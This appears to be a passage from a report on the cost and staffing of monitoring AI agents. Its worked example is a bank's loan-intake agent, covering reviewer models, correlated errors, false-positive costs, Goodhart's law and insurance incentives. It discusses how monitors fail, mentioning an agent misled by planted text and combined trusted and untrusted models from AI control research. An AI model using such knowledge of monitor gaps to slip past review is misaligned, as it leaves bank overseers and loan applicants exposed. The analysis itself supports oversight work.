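A second model could read the trace behind each alert before a person does. Reading 1,010 traces a day, at 20,000 tokens each, would cost about $20. If the model dismissed 99% of the false alerts and passed on 95% of the real ones, people would get 19 alerts a day, nine of them real. Overall recall would fall from 95% to about 90%.

That calculation again assumes independent errors. A reviewer built on the same language model as the intake agent may misread the same blurred payslip or be misled by the same planted text. A mistake in the lending rules also affects both if they get the same instructions. Running the reviewer on a different model may prevent the shared misreading, but not if the reviewer receives only the summary. The reviewer also needs separate evidence, such as the applicant's bank statements.

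Some evidence supports mixing reviewers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who got better results by combining weak but trusted models, strong but untrusted models and expensive human oversight than by using any one of them alone. But an automated reviewer that reads only alerts cannot find a violation the monitor failed to flag. Automated review also has to fit into people's work. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow.

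### Staffing, incentives and the pace of change

Participants in NIST's workshops raised many of the same problems, including the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially when agent tasks are long or a person has to take part. Rao and colleagues give no cost figures, and they list the balance between automated and human checking as an open question. They cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by using a slightly weaker model because its reasoning is easier to monitor.

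Participants found it hard to hire experts and to train existing employees. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence". So adding reviewers will not help the bank much if nobody on its staff can choose what to monitor.

Suppliers also have little incentive to build monitoring, because some customers will not pay extra for it. Participants described a habit of moving fast even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are judged by it. Security teams are exposed to this problem, since 54.1% of analysts in the older Tines survey said their employers judged them by their average time to investigate. A loan reviewer judged the same way could improve her figures by clearing alerts without reading them.

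Frequent changes make earlier calibration less useful. Participants described difficulty keeping up with vendors' releases and checking new features before they go into use. Suppose a model update makes the intake agent's summaries longer, and the monitor's false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Review time rises overnight from 1.6 hours to nine, and a team sized for last month's traffic falls behind. The bank can avoid this by running each update on stored applications and counting the alerts before deploying it.

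### Who pays

The bank pays for monitoring first, and may pass the cost on to borrowers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, review alone costs about $1.5 million a year. Most of that is spent on reading false alerts, so the bank has a good reason to invest in a more precise monitor. It has less reason to look for harms that only applicants suffer, such as a refusal based on an incorrect income figure, unless a regulator or a court makes those harms expensive for the bank.

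Insurers could give companies a financial reason to monitor their AI agents. The law firm Browne Jacobson suggests in *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance* that monitoring may become a minimum condition for cover, as multi-factor authentication did for cyber insurance. A company without it might have to bear more of each loss itself, accept lower coverage limits, or go without a policy. The firm reasons that insurers have little loss history for AI agents, and that monitoring data could partly make up for this. IFA Magazine carries a similar proposal for insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that monitor their AI.

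These are expectations, and neither publication cites a policy with such terms. Browne Jacobson draws on an article by the head of Raids AI, a company with a commercial interest in AI monitoring. A discount would also have to be large to matter. A 10% discount on a $500,000 premium would cover about 12 days of the bank's review at the higher false-positive rate.

Monitoring can also give an insurer grounds to contest a company's claim. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logs, slow responses to alerts, and problems that were visible in the data before the loss. If a bank leaves 63% of its alerts unread, as the average organisation in the Ponemon study does, its insurer may find the relevant warning among them and contest the claim. The bank might decide it is safer to generate fewer alerts. Insurers would therefore need to assess how good the monitoring is as well as whether it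 exists, which Browne Jacobson also recommends.

For small lenders, the problem is fixed costs. A lender with 20 applications a day would pay about $2 a day for machine checks and spend less than an hour on alerts, even at a false-positive rate of 1%. But it also needs a gateway, someone to maintain the rules, and a trained reviewer with a deputy. If these cost $200,000 a year, they add 27 cents to each application at the large bank and $27 at the small lender. The small lender also needs 100 days to collect as much evidence about its monitor as the large bank gets in one day.

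The lender could buy a finished loan system from a provider that spreads the fixed costs over many customers. In the EU, that would also leave post-market monitoring with the provider, though the lender would still need its own people to oversee the system. With one violation every ten days among about 100 false alerts, those people would get very little practice in recognising a real violation.
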